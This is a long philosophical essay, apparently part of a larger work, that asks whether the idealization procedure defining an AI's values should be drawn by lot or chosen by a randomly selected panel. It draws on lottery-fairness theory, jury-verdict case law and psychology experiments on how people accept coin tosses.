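People can have good reasons to use a method that ignores reasons. *Taming Chance* (Elster, 1987) credits this observation to Thomas Gataker, an English clergyman who wrote a treatise on lots in 1619. A hiker at a fork in the forest may have no reason to prefer either path but still have a good reason to toss a coin and keep walking.

Elster's three cases for a lottery (indifference, uncertainty and the lack of a common measure) are cases where reasons can fail to settle a choice. Uncertainty includes cases where people could find the better option, but the search would not be worth it. A common measure is missing when a hospital with one kidney has to compare the social usefulness of a tax lawyer with that of a public defender, or a general's past services with a factory worker's.

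Elster's main example of uncertainty is contested child custody, the kind of dispute in which a Michigan judge was reprimanded for tossing a coin. Unless one parent is clearly unfit, Elster argues, nobody can show which parent the child would do better with. Even if a court could work this out, the litigation would make the parents more hostile to each other, which would hurt the child more than a slightly better placement would help. He therefore favours deciding such cases by lottery.

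This argument can hold even when there are more reasons to find, as long as looking for them does more harm than good. Advocates of drawing an idealization procedure by lot might therefore rely on the danger of delay alone. But the custody argument works because the difference between two fit parents is usually small. Two idealization procedures could lead to enormously different futures, so finding out which is better would be worth a great deal of time and effort. Delay would have to be very dangerous to justify drawing lots instead.

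Philosophers have a test that separates indifference from the other two cases. If two options are exactly tied, any small improvement to one should break the tie. Suppose a woman cannot rank coherent extrapolated volition against a long deliberation, and engineers then add one more safety check to the first. If she still cannot rank them, the options were not tied. Either they share no common measure or she doesn't know enough to compare them. The test doesn't show which, and this is a difficulty for advocates of a draw, because more research would help only if she lacks knowledge.

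Elster criticizes people who keep looking for reasons anyway. He says they prefer "the rituals of reason" to accepting its limits, and compares the habit to an addiction. He cites an unpublished experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which subjects could take one of two apartments or keep searching and risk losing both. Some subjects saw two good apartments, one better on price and the other on distance from campus. Others saw two fairly poor ones, one of which was better on both counts. More of the first group kept searching, apparently because avoiding a hard comparison mattered more to them than getting a good apartment.

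The political theorist Peter Stone, who has written a book defending lotteries, makes a similar complaint in an *Unthinkable* column in The Irish Times about awarding college places by lot. He thinks critics of lotteries assume there must be a good reason for choosing between the options, even though nobody has found it yet. That is a fair reply about two school-leavers with equal exam points, but it is weaker for idealization procedures, which so few people have studied that it is reasonable to keep looking for a reason.

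If no reason favours one procedure over another, somebody still has to explain why organisers should use a lottery and not another arbitrary rule, such as adopting the oldest procedure or the first in alphabetical order. Elster considers comparable rules for choosing people, like taking the tallest or the most beautiful, and prefers lotteries because they are simple, work for any set of options and are hard to exploit. Other arbitrary rules also tend to favour somebody. Taking the tallest, for example, favours people who already earn more. The problem is more obvious with idealization procedures, since anyone who proposed taking the oldest would know that Yudkowsky published his in 2004 and Christiano in 2012.

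### Picking, choosing and opting

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in their 1977 article *Picking and Choosing*. People choose when they take an option because they prefer it, and pick when they are indifferent between the options but would rather have one of them than none. A shopper chooses tomato soup over mushroom, then picks one of twenty identical cans of tomato. She has no reason for taking that can rather than another, and she has done nothing wrong.

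Stone's *The Concept of Picking* separates picking from selection by a formal lottery, such as a coin toss, and argues that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. A shopper picking one of several cans only has to show that the cans were alike. Organisers who drew an idealization procedure by lot could not say that the shortlisted procedures were alike, so they would have to defend their choice to use a lottery when they could not choose among the procedures.

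Even a careful lottery includes one small act of picking. If organisers roll a die to choose among three procedures, somebody has to assign its faces, for example one and two to coherent extrapolated volition, three and four to Christiano's proposal, and five and six to a long deliberation. They could roll another die to make the assignment, but then somebody would have to assign that die's faces. Elster points out that at some stage a person must simply match results to options.

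That step is harmless only if nobody can predict the roll. Elster tells the story of Darius and his rivals, who agreed to give the Persian empire to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place. Darius had already taken his horse there with a mare. To guard against inside knowledge, Elster suggests that one party propose the random event and another decide which result stands for which option. Using a past event also prevents tampering like Darius's, because nobody can change its outcome.

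Ullmann-Margalit later wrote about another kind of decision, which she called opting, that is likely to change the beliefs and values of the person who makes it. Someone who emigrates at twenty may judge the move at fifty by standards she learned in the new country. Adopting an idealization procedure would be a decision of this kind for everyone at once, since the procedure is meant to revise the values by which people would judge it.

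### Keeping bad reasons out

Lotteries can be useful even when good reasons are available, because bad ones may be available too. According to a review of Stone's *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his main claim is that a lottery has a "sanitizing effect" that keeps bad reasons out of a decision. It also keeps out good reasons, so he recommends a lottery when the bad reasons it blocks outweigh the good ones.

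The two methods exclude reasons at different points. When organisers draw a panel, no official can give a seat to a friend or keep out a troublemaker. But the panel's members can then vote for any reason. One may vote for the long deliberation because she has noticed a defect in the rival procedures, and another because he dislikes the inventor of one of them. When organisers draw the procedure itself, neither reason affects the final selection.

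Whether that is a good trade depends on how well the organisers screened the shortlist. Stone's test would favour the panel if they were careless, but the draw if they were thorough, since much of what could still sway a vote might then be national rivalry or loyalty to a company. Buchstein thinks political polarisation has made it harder for panels to agree on reasonable decisions, and less attractive to rely on them than it was ten years earlier.

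The sanitizing effect covers only the choices made at random, so it doesn't cover the writing of the shortlist. Bad reasons can also affect a badly run draw. Elster describes a New Jersey court that found fault with jury selection in Atlantic City. The list held about 180,000 names for 130,000 eligible people, so many had two chances of selection. Officials had also sorted the names by their fifth letter, so people whose surnames shared a fifth letter often ended up on the same panel. Nobody can say why a fair draw picked one citizen and not her neighbour, but in Atlantic City the explanation was sometimes a duplicate entry or the fifth letter of a surname, and neither is a good reason to choose a juror.

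Many people object to any use of chance in serious matters, on the grounds that reason should settle important decisions and that lots trivialise them. Parker (2011), in *Randomness and Legitimacy in Selecting Democratic Representatives*, surveys this objection. The eighteenth-century philosopher William Godwin called sortition "contemptible cowardice". Parker replies that it can be rational to set reasons aside when selecting officials, and that bodies chosen at random can be expected to decide well. This reply supports drawing deliberators much better than drawing the procedure, because people chosen by lot can still reason about which procedure to adopt, while drawing the procedure itself settles the question without further reasoning.

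### Verdicts without reasons

Unlike a draw among procedures, a panel of people drawn by lot can seemingly justify its result, but it may not do so. Jurors, the best-known decision-makers chosen by lot, usually give no reasons. When the European Court of Human Rights examined the matter in *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the only exceptions among European countries with traditional juries were Spain and the Swiss canton of Geneva. Spanish jurors had to list the facts they considered proved and briefly explain why.

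Richard Taxquet was one of eight people tried in Liège for the 1991 murder of a Belgian politician and the attempted murder of the politician's partner. The presiding judge asked the jurors 32 questions. Four were about whether Taxquet was guilty of the killing and the attempted killing, through any of a long list of forms of participation, and whether each was premeditated. The jurors answered yes to all four, and the court sentenced him to twenty years. He complained that he had no way of knowing what had convinced them. The Belgian government replied that the jurors came from the people and so had their own legitimacy, and that the jury's composition was the main safeguard against arbitrary justice.

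Taxquet won, but the ruling did not require juries to give reasons. As Solicitors Journal's *Judge and jury* explains, the judges held that an unreasoned verdict can be fair if other safeguards let the convicted person understand it. These safeguards include directions from the trial judge, questions specific to each defendant, and a right of appeal. In an earlier French case, that of Maurice Papon, the jurors had answered 768 questions, and their answers served as a rough explanation. Still, ECHR Blog (2011) reproduces the abstract of a law review article arguing that some of the judges' remarks in Taxquet could threaten the tradition of unreasoned verdicts.

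Organisers could borrow these safeguards for a panel by publishing the evidence and asking members specific questions, such as whether people could halt each procedure after it had started and whether it gave everyone equal weight. Outsiders could then infer much of the panel's reasoning from the answers. Without such questions, a panel's vote would be harder to understand than a jury's verdict. A guilty verdict implies a reason, since the law requires jurors to be convinced that the evidence proves the charge, but a bare vote for coherent extrapolated volition implies only that more members wanted it than wanted any other option.

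People accept jury verdicts that come without stated reasons because they assume the jurors had reasons, and they do not extend this acceptance to lotteries. The Louisville jurors who tossed a coin returned a verdict in the usual form, but it did not stand. In a 2012 comment on Equality by Lot's *Sanitization, Arrationality or should it be called Super-Humanity?* (2012), Stone distinguishes a process that tracks reasons from one that makes them explicit. Jury trials are supposed to track reasons without making them explicit. A panel could do both, while a draw among procedures does neither at the final step. The better argument for panels is therefore that their members respond to reasons, whether or not they write any down.

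### Reasons that members give

A panel's written reasons may explain less of its decision than they seem to. Suppose 60 of 101 members vote for a long deliberation, some because they expect it to leave their religious traditions intact and others because they expect it to weaken those traditions. Each member could answer the woman in Lagos, but the two groups' answers would contradict each other. A report signed by all 60 could include only the reasons they shared, which might be little more than a dislike of the alternatives.

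Asking members specific questions can make this worse. Suppose the organisers ask whether coherent extrapolated volition is safe and whether it is fair, and everyone agrees to adopt it only if it is both. Of the 101 members, 34 think it is safe and fair, 34 think it is safe but unfair, and 33 think it is fair but unsafe. So 68 members think it is safe and 67 think it is fair, but 67 would vote against adopting it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The panel can vote on the procedure as a whole and reject an option it has just judged both safe and fair, or follow its answers to the two questions and adopt an option that two thirds of its members oppose.

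Members may also find their reasons after they have decided. Elster cites research showing that after a close decision, people tend to rearrange the arguments until the option they chose looks clearly superior. Some do this before they choose, by trying different ways of looking at the problem until one option has an obvious advantage. Without anyone lying, a panel that split 52 to 49 could easily write a report in which the result never seems to have been in doubt.

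Sometimes people other than the jurors write the reasons for a verdict. After the *Taxquet* case first came before the European Court of Human Rights, Belgium passed a law requiring its criminal courts to state the main reasons for a jury's verdict. In Norway, judges who had taken no part in the jurors' deliberations sometimes had to explain convictions, and a Strasbourg judge doubted that their explanations reflected what the jurors had thought.

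In a later Belgian case, a jury convicted a woman of murdering her five children, although three psychiatrists had concluded unanimously that she could not control her actions at the time. The jurors did not explain why they disagreed with the psychiatrists. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights found by ten votes to seven that her trial had been fair, partly because the later judgment on her sentence mentioned her determination and the cold-blooded way she had acted. Professional judges drafted that judgment. They had sat through the trial and decided the sentence with the jurors, but they had not been present when the jurors discussed her guilt.

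A panel on idealization would probably have a secretariat write its report, which would create the same risk. Organisers could reduce it by having each member write a few sentences about their reasons before the vote, and publishing these unedited. The statements would be messier than an official report but much better evidence of why people voted as they did.

Even sincere reasons don't fully explain why one procedure won. When the public is almost evenly split between A and B, a different draw could easily have seated a panel that published a case for B and believed it just as firmly. If the woman in Lagos then asked why she had to live with this panel's conclusions, the only answer would be that the lot fell that way, just as if the procedure itself had been drawn. If opinion is lopsided and the panel is large, the luck of who was drawn hardly affects which procedure wins.

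### When only one step lacks a reason

Defenders of drawing the procedure can point out that the winning procedure may itself produce many reasons. People will argue for generations if long deliberation is drawn, and a modelled human brain will reflect for centuries if Christiano's procedure is drawn. When the woman asks why the AI won't dam her river, she might receive a better explanation than any government has ever given her, and only the selection of the procedure would lack a reason.

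Every chain of reasons also has a starting point, which depends partly on chance. People do not choose their parents, first language or century of birth, and all of these affect which arguments convince them. Shkurko reports a common argument that, because such natural lotteries already decide so much, using chance openly is more rational than leaving it hidden. On this view, a public draw among three decent procedures is no worse a starting point than the accidents that shaped the people who would otherwise decide.

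But the draw would also settle what counts as a good reason from then on. Suppose the AI explains that idealized people would want the river left alone. That is a reason under the definition of idealized people that was drawn. If a different definition had been drawn, the AI might have built the dam and explained its decision just as carefully and at the same length. However many such reasons the AI gives, they all depend on the draw, so they can't justify using one definition rather than another.

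Some of the AI's decisions would not depend on the draw. If every procedure on the shortlist would protect the river, the woman can be told so, and it no longer matters to her which one won. A capable AI might be able to estimate what the losing procedures would have recommended, just as it would have to estimate what the winning one recommends. The lack of a reason for picking one procedure over another matters only where they disagree, and nobody knows how often they would.

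People's later approval can't supply the missing reasons either, just as a cult's converts can't vouch for the cult. Comparisons with ordinary policy are also misleading, because the winning procedure changes people's values. Shkurko mentions a hypothetical scheme of Elster's for choosing laws at random, on the grounds that parties alternate in power and bring in opposing bills anyway. A country that drew a bad law this way could still recognise it as bad by its old standards.

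A panel's choice would fix the later reasons just as firmly as a draw would, so this objection applies to both methods. The panel's members would also judge by present values, which the chosen procedure might later reject. Suppose most of them chose a long deliberation because they believed that no machine could understand religious faith, and fifty years later people concluded that this was false. People would then know that the panel had chosen for a bad reason, and they could reopen the question if the procedure allowed it. After a draw, they could examine only the reasons for the shortlist.

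## What can be said to those who lose the draw?

Suppose the woman in Lagos wanted the long deliberation, and the AI follows coherent extrapolated volition instead. Good reasons for the shortlist might convince her that the winning procedure is decent. She could still ask why she should accept losing when other people got what they wanted.

### Who the losers are

When organisers draw the procedure itself, the losers are the people who backed a procedure that wasn't drawn, however many there are. When organisers draw a panel to choose the procedure, the losers are the people who backed one that the panel rejected, and nearly all of them will have had no seat. A few hundred may have sat on the panel and been outvoted, and organisers can at least tell them that they had their say.

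Some people lose before the draw, because their preferred procedure never reaches the shortlist. Someone who has never heard of idealization procedures might first learn that they have lost when the AI refuses them something that a rival procedure would have allowed.

The methods also produce different numbers of losers. If 60% of the public favours A over B, an equal draw between the two disappoints half the public on average, because it is as likely to disappoint the 60% as the 40%. A panel of 101 disappoints about 40% on average, since it almost always picks A. The organisers of an equal draw therefore have more losers to answer on average, but they can tell them that both options had the same chance, which is often false for the losers of a panel.

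### Is a chance worth anything once it is lost?

One answer is that the loser had the same chance as everybody else. *Selecting people randomly* (Broome 1984) asks when fairness requires choosing people at random, and Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains the theory that came out of that work. On this theory, a person has a claim to a good when someone owes it to them in particular. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal treatment. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only perfectly fair course is to give it to neither. That would waste the kidney, so a doctor should accept some unfairness and give it to one of them. A lottery reduces the unfairness by giving the patients equal chances, though the results are still unequal.

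In *Fairness*, a 1990 paper that Piller quotes, Broome wrote that a lottery can give each person "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". Many readers took him to mean that a chance of a kidney is a lesser substitute for the kidney. Piller admits that the wording invites this reading, but argues that a lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness, not the patient's claim. On the first reading, organisers could tell a loser that they had given her something. On Piller's reading, they could tell her only that they had treated her and the winners alike in one respect, and that the remaining unfairness was worth accepting.

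For an AI, the equivalent of wasting the kidney is adopting none of the procedures, which some losers might have preferred. Piller gives the example of two rival states that would rather see a prestigious project go to neither than risk the other winning it by lot. Governments backing different idealization procedures could easily feel the same way. To answer them in Broome's terms, organisers would have to show that adopting no procedure would have been worse, which they could do only if delay was dangerous.

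It is also unclear whether anyone has a claim, in Broome's sense, to have her favourite procedure adopted. Nobody owes a person the AI she prefers in the way a hospital owes its patients treatment. She may instead have a claim to equal consideration when somebody chooses the procedure. If people do have claims to particular procedures, those claims may differ in strength, since one person might expect a procedure to destroy her religion while another merely finds a rival procedure more elegant.

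In such cases, Broome would give weaker claims a smaller chance rather than none. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects with the example of a medicine that could save either one person's life or another's little finger. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the finger wins seems wrong to him. Piller replies that Broome wouldn't recommend a lottery when claims are so unequal, because giving the medicine directly to the stronger claimant would be fairer. By the same reasoning, organisers shouldn't hold a draw between a group that stands to lose everything it values and one that has only a mild preference.

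Wasserman (1996) objects in *Let them Eat Chances* that a chance does not feed anyone. A starving man who loses a draw for a loaf is as hungry as if there had been no draw. Wasserman did see some value in lotteries, because they can show people that the organisers respect them equally. But he mocked the idea that the chance is itself a good, asking whether it would gain value the longer someone held it.

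Boyle (2017), in *Strictly Eating Chances*, argues that people must get something out of having a chance, since millions buy lottery tickets that lose money on average. For oversubscribed schools, he proposes drawing a quarter of the places each week for four weeks, so that families could hope for longer and those who kept losing would have time to get used to the result. He thinks the worst method is to announce that a lottery has already taken place and read out the winners. Organisers can't adopt an idealization procedure in quarters, but they could announce the date of a draw long in advance and hold it in public. However, the benefit Boyle describes is mainly hope, which people no longer have once they have lost.

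A more formal defence of chances uses Bradley's (2014) hypothesis, in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, that they can have diminishing marginal value. In standard theory, a rise from no chance to 50% is worth as much as a rise from 50% to certainty. If the first rise is worth more, sharing chances equally makes people better off in total. For example, if a chance is worth its square root (an arbitrary choice that fits the hypothesis) and 60% of the public supports A, an equal draw between A and B gives everyone a 50% chance, worth 0.71. A panel of 101 that decides by majority gives A's supporters a 98% chance and B's supporters 2%, worth 0.65 on average. Without diminishing value, the panel would be better, by 0.60 to 0.50. This could justify organisers' choice of the draw beforehand, but it doesn't console a loser, whose chance has since fallen to zero.

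### Do organisers owe anyone a lottery?

Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, doubts the view, held by many philosophers, that a rescuer who can save only one of two castaways must draw lots when nothing else separates them. He first argues against the idea that a chance is a benefit. If someone hands out can openers to several hungry people before deciding who gets the only can of food, each of them should take one. But it would be a cruel joke to tell those who went hungry that at least they got an opener.

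In another of Henning's examples, the rescuer has already written a name on a piece of paper, and you think it is equally likely to be yours or the other castaway's. Henning sees no reason for you to pay to have the rescuer toss a coin instead, because your chance of survival would be the same. Anyone who valued the coin toss more would be counting that 50% chance twice.

Piller says that these arguments miss Broome, since Broome's theory doesn't need chances to be goods. That seems right, but Henning separately objects to the claim that only a lottery keeps bad motives out. A rescuer who saves whoever blinks next is just as impartial, and so is one who simply picks, if he has no motive for preferring either person. Yet Henning concedes that people who lose a fair lottery get a better answer. They can be told that both people had the same chance, while a rescuer who picked can only say that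 there was no particular reason.

Henning accepts that public institutions may have a duty to make their impartiality visible, but he thinks lotteries are a poor way to do it. If an agency repeatedly has to choose between rescuing a man and rescuing a woman, it can alternate between them. This is transparently impartial and also guarantees an even result. Developers couldn't alternate between idealization procedures, because they would adopt one only once. Few people would believe that a company had picked a procedure without caring which one it was. Henning's doubts about lotteries are therefore weaker here than in the lifeboat case.

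He also rejects the comforting thought that, after a coin toss, nobody chose who would die. The rescuer chose to let the coin settle it and which side stood for whom. Organisers of a draw likewise can't tell losers that only chance was responsible.

Another possible answer is that the loser agreed to the draw. If two people with equal claims to a car decide to toss for it, the one who loses has given up her claim and can't fairly complain. Without that agreement, as Henning says, neither can call heads, toss a coin and drive off. The organised backers of A and B could sign an agreement before a draw, but most of the world's population could not. Agreement may also count for little if people give it only to avoid something worse. Henning considers castaways who accept a lottery only because they fear that the rescuer would otherwise give them worse odds, and compares this to letting a man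 beat you up because he might do something worse. If a company threatened to install its own favourite procedure unless the world accepted a draw, people's acceptance would have much the same defect.

### "You could easily have won"

The political philosopher Kai Spiekermann thinks losers are entitled to a reason after the event, even if the odds beforehand were equal. In *Good reasons for losers* (2022), he says it should be true that the result "could easily have gone the other way" and that the loser could then have won. By "easily" he means that a small change would have reversed the result, not that a reversal was probable.

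He builds the theory on four ways to give one good to either Y or Z, who have equal claims. As far as anyone knows beforehand, each has a 50% chance in all four:

1. Coin toss: Y gets the good if a fair coin lands heads, and Z gets it otherwise.
2. Symmetric conception: Exactly one of the two has a date of conception that is an even day of the month. Nobody knows whose it is until a test reveals it, and that person gets the good.
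3. Asymmetric conception: Y gets the good if Y's date of conception is even, and Z gets it otherwise. Z's own date doesn't matter.
4. Old university numbers: Y and Z are both 50. As applicants, each received a random number that decided where they studied, as some Dutch degree programmes once did, and Y went to Amsterdam and Z to Groningen. Everyone has long forgotten the numbers, but whoever has the lower one now gets the good.

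Spiekermann's answer holds for the loser of the coin toss, since the slightest difference in the throw could have reversed the result. In symmetric conception, the loser could have won only if his parents had conceived on another date, but then a different sperm would almost certainly have fertilised the egg and somebody else would have been born. In asymmetric conception, this is true of Y but not of Z, who would have won if a stranger's date had been different. It is unfair that Y, on losing, would get a worse answer than Z would. Z could have had a lower university number, but then he would have studied in Amsterdam, made other friends and dated other people, so the man who won would have been Z only in a thin sense.

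| Method | Could the same person have won? | Would he have been much like the loser? | Is the answer equally good for Y and Z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetric conception | No | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric conception | Z could, Y could not | Z yes, Y no | No |
| Old university numbers | Yes | Only weakly | Yes |

The columns, together with easy reversal, which all four methods satisfy, are Spiekermann's requirements for a good lottery. His main reason for them is respect. He imagines a Republican telling his former partner, a Democratic activist, that they would have been a great couple without her politics. The remark is disrespectful because she wouldn't be herself without her politics. Telling a loser that he would have won if he had been someone else is similarly disrespectful. A fresh coin toss also spares people from learning that their hopes were vain all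 along.

If the laws of physics fix everything in advance, even a coin could only have landed as it did. Spiekermann replies that no human being, however well equipped, could predict a well-thrown coin, and he thinks this is enough to make it true, from a human point of view, that the other person could have won. By contrast, somebody could have looked up the university numbers at any time.

### Giving that answer to an AI's losers

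Spiekermann doesn't write about AI, so applying his theory to idealization procedures is an inference. An equal draw between A and B fares well under the theory. The person drawing could have picked the other ticket by moving her hand slightly. B's supporters would then have won and A's supporters lost, with all of them remaining exactly who they were.

The draw has to be a new event, though. Elster recommended using a past event because nobody can tamper with it. Wasserman, who thinks equal ignorance is enough for fairness, suggested using facts such as the number of stars in a newly discovered cluster. By Spiekermann's standard, using a past event would be worse than drawing a ticket, since one side would never have had a real chance. Organisers can guard against tampering in other ways, such as by letting each side shake the urn.

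Poor mixing is a harder problem. Wasserman begins with the American draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970, in which the results clustered in ways that thorough mixing would hardly ever produce. People could notice the clusters because each lottery had hundreds of results. A single draw between two tickets would show no such pattern even if the result were nearly fixed, so organisers would need to test the equipment many times beforehand.

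The part of Spiekermann's answer about fair odds is more troublesome. A woman whose view 95% of people share might lose to a procedure that 5% support. She could accept that the result might easily have gone her way and still ask why it was so uncertain. Spiekermann's examples concern people with equal claims to a good, so they don't settle whether two procedures with very unequal support should have equal chances.

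When organisers draw a panel, they could tell a loser that she might have had a seat. With 1,000 seats and 8 billion people, her chance was one in 8 million. A small change in the random numbers might have seated her, so in that sense it could easily have happened. But Spiekermann also wants the loser's victory to have been reasonably likely, and a seat would have given her only one vote in a thousand.

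The other thing that can be said to her is that her view could have won. That is true if opinion was close, since a panel of this size would side with a 48% minority about one time in ten. If she belonged to a 40% minority, nearly every panel of a thousand that organisers could have drawn would have had a majority for A. According to Spiekermann, Broome thinks a person has a complaint if her winning was "never on the cards", and a win for a 40% minority practically never was.

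### "People like you heard your case"

Panel organisers can instead tell her that people like her heard her case and were not persuaded, which can be a much better answer than pointing to luck. If 40% of the public shares her view, about 400 members of a panel of 1,000 will probably begin on her side. Perhaps 120 of them change their minds and publish their reasons. She can read those reasons and may come to agree, and then she is no longer a loser. A drawn ticket could never persuade her in this way. If she still disagrees, she at least knows that others argued for her view and that it lost for reasons she can examine and criticise.

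This answer makes several factual claims, any of which can be false. It is true only if someone competent presented her case and members who shared her view spoke up. One of the Scottish windfarm juries ended up with a single supporter of wind energy, who felt alone. It also matters whether anyone changed their mind. If 400 members arrived on her side and the same 400 left on it, organisers can tell her only that the other 600 disagreed, and she already knew she was outnumbered.

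The answer is weakest for a permanent minority, a group whose view depends so much on its own religion or way of life that outsiders will rarely adopt it. A community of 800,000 is one ten-thousandth of humanity, so a panel of 1,000 drawn from everyone would include none of its members about nine times in ten. It would then be false to say that people like them had heard the case. Organisers could reserve a seat or two for the community, but its members would still be outvoted, perhaps only because the rest of the panel had never lived as they do.

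In ordinary politics, a minority can trade its votes for concessions, win on other issues or run some of its own affairs. It might have none of these options under a single value target for the whole world. If its favoured procedure is on the shortlist, a draw with equal odds gives it a real chance of winning. If it loses, it doesn't have to accept the judgement of people who don't understand it, and it can be told that it could easily have won. That is a better answer than any a panel could give.

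A lottery that gives minorities an equal chance would give the same chance to a sect that wanted an AI to impose its faith on everybody else. Organisers can offer minorities these odds only if they first remove procedures that would let the winners oppress the losers, and this screening may also remove what some minorities want most.

Some minorities would lose whatever the result of the draw. Spiekermann discusses a case in which a million children will die without a vaccine, but the vaccine will kill 1,000 of them. In one version, random complications decide who dies. In another, 1,000 children have genes that make the vaccine fatal, and there is no time to find out who they are. The philosopher Johann Frick sees no important difference, since each child faces the same one-in-a-thousand risk as far as anyone can tell. Spiekermann disagrees, because in the second version the children who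 die could never have been among the survivors. A community is in a similar position if every shortlisted procedure would gradually dissolve its traditions. Nobody can truthfully tell its members that they could have won, and only a different shortlist would have helped them.

Organisers might also be able to tell losers that their values still count. If a supporter of long deliberation loses to coherent extrapolated volition, the AI still extrapolates her wishes along with other people's, so she could get her way on many later questions. If the AI idealizes only one modelled person, organisers can't offer this consolation to anyone else. The answer becomes dubious if the AI adds that a wiser version of the loser would have accepted the result, because she may find that version of herself unfamiliar.

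### Losing for good

People who lose a vote can usually campaign again, and two people who share a car can take turns. People who lose a draw over an AI's lasting value target can do neither. Organisers couldn't run procedure A for fifty years and then switch to procedure B, because by then A would have changed the people B was supposed to benefit.

Spiekermann's answer also weakens with time, though he doesn't consider this. On the day of the draw, a loser is almost identical to the person she would have been if she had won. Thirty years later she has spent half her life under A, and the person she would have been under B might have different friends, beliefs and ambitions. It is still true that she could have won, but she may find it harder to care because she no longer resembles the person who would have enjoyed the victory.

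It is false to tell people born after the draw that they could have won. An AI that reshapes the world will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so a different result would have led to different people being born, as in the conception cases. Hardly anyone born a few decades after the draw would have existed if the other side had won. Panel organisers also can't tell them that people like them heard their case, because they had no case yet and the members who decided had grown up in a world that the AI has since replaced.

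Someone born under A can object to an AI that serves values she rejects, just as a woman whose parents met because of a dictatorship can object to living under it. It may still seem odd to call her a loser, because she owes her existence to the result of the draw and, if her life is good, it is hard to say that the draw made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. She may also be less likely to object than she should be, since A helped to form her opinions.

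Every constitution eventually governs people who had no part in making it, but its defenders can point out that each generation is able to amend it. Supporters of an idealization procedure could say the same only if the procedure allowed revision. Otherwise, the advantage an equal draw has in answering losers would last only as long as the people who were alive when it was held. A century later, the organisers' successors could offer only the reasons for the shortlist.

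## How do people react to results reached by lot?

Someone who loses a lottery can reject a good answer from the organisers or be content with a bad one, so arguments about what they owe her don't settle how she will react. Experiments and surveys can test whether people accept a decision and whether they believe it has the moral standing to bind them (its perceived legitimacy). Psychologists have tested reactions to coin tosses, economists have compared rules that groups voted for with rules that a computer picked at random, and political scientists have surveyed opinion about panels drawn by lot. These studies concern hospital beds, small sums of money and public policy, so any conclusion drawn from them about an AI's value target is an inference.

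### One free bed

Keren and Teigen ran ten experiments with about 1,700 participants, nearly all students in the Netherlands. Most used the same story. An ambulance brings in a woman of 69 and a man of 32 after a car crash that was the man's fault. Both need intensive care to survive, and the hospital has one free bed. One doctor would save the woman because she did nothing wrong. Another would save the man because he has more years ahead of him. A third thinks the two arguments are equally strong.

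When 61 students said which doctor they agreed with, 36 (59%) sided with the third. Another 58 students had to say what the hospital should do. In their version, the third doctor recommended tossing a coin, and only 10 students (17%) wanted to do that.

Different students answered the two questions, so the result doesn't show that any one student was inconsistent. But if the groups were alike, at least four in ten students found the reasons balanced and still wouldn't have used the coin. They would have picked a patient without a reason they thought decisive. Some of the gap may come from the question about the doctors, since agreeing with the third doctor is an easy way to avoid taking sides. Keren and Teigen make the related point that a choice commits people in a way that a judgement does not.

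The 17% figure is also the lowest of four results. In later experiments, three more groups read nearly the same story, and the shares choosing the coin were 31%, 23% and 30%. Across all four groups, 49 of 199 students, or about a quarter, would have tossed it.

| Situation | Thought the two sides equally strong | Would toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| One bed, two crash victims | 59% | 17% |
| The same, asked what would be fairest | 76% | 36% |
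| The same, with both doctors refusing to budge | 72% | 48% |
| The same, after a doctor asks if anything is better than chance | 57% | 40% |
| One kidney, two patients | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or concert | 42% | 52% |

### When people mind the coin less

Students were more willing to accept a coin toss when less was at stake. For a night out, they were about as willing to toss a coin as to call the options balanced. Choosing an idealization procedure is far more serious than any decision in the table, so the trend points to an acceptance rate below a quarter. The trend rests on only three kinds of decision and on students from different universities, so it shows a direction but can't give an exact rate.

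Making the loss less severe did not make students more willing to toss a coin. In one version the hospital had two intensive-care units, a new one that gave its patient an 80% chance of survival and an old one that gave 40%. In that version 29% of students were willing to toss a coin for the new unit, compared with 31% when there was only one bed. The experiment gives little reason to expect that a draw for an AI would be more popular if people were told that the losers would still count for something, for example because coherent extrapolated volition would extrapolate their wishes too.

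Deadlock made a bigger difference. When the story stressed that neither doctor would give way, support for the coin rose from 23% to 48%. That fits Swedish politicians' tolerance for lots after tied votes. People would probably resist a draw more if it were held before the argument had visibly failed, though most students rejected the coin even when the doctors were deadlocked.

Keren and Teigen also tested whether people object less when the options are alike. They replaced the young man and the old woman with two middle-aged women and didn't mention who caused the crash, leaving no reason to favour either. Each participant rated both versions, one after the other. In the first ratings, the coin toss scored 3.0 out of 10 for acceptability with the two women and 3.3 with the original pair, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second ratings, made with the other version in mind,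 it scored 5.5 with the two women and 1.7 with the original pair. People evidently don't notice how alike the options are until they can compare them with others.

This matters for a shortlist, because a century of public debate and a simulation of one human mind are very different procedures. Anyone who compared a draw between those two with a more familiar one, such as a draw for school places among equally qualified children, would be in the same position as the participants who gave 1.7.

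Ratings of the coin toss rose most when the person deciding had a conflict of interest. In the kidney story, participants rated a coin toss 3.7 out of 10, against about 6.4 for the doctor simply giving the kidney to one of the patients. When the doctor was a distant relative of one patient, they rated the coin toss 5.5 and giving the kidney to the relative about 6.1, so the coin toss became roughly as acceptable as the biased doctor's choice but not clearly better.

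A company choosing the value target of its own AI has the same kind of conflict of interest, so a draw may look better to people who would otherwise have to rely on the company's judgement. A panel would also take the decision away from the company. Keren and Teigen note that the obvious remedy in the hospital was a doctor with no ties to either patient, but their story left no time to find one.

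In all these stories, two people compete for one thing, and the coin at least gives both the same chance. Keren and Teigen mention an unpublished experiment without this competition, in which a doctor who can't decide between two treatments for a single cancer patient tosses a coin. Participants strongly disliked this even though nobody lost out to anybody else, so they must have objected to how the doctor decided. Choosing a procedure to idealize the values of all humanity resembles this case at least as much as the kidney case, since the same procedure would apply to everyone. A draw with equal odds could therefore offend people even if they accept the odds.

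### "An equal chance" against a coin

In another experiment, the researchers described the same random option in three ways. When the option was to toss a coin, 30% of participants chose it, compared with 67% when it was to "use a random device" and 78% when it was to give both victims an equal chance of being saved. Keren and Teigen sum up the result by saying that people approve of the principle of random choice but hate the practice.

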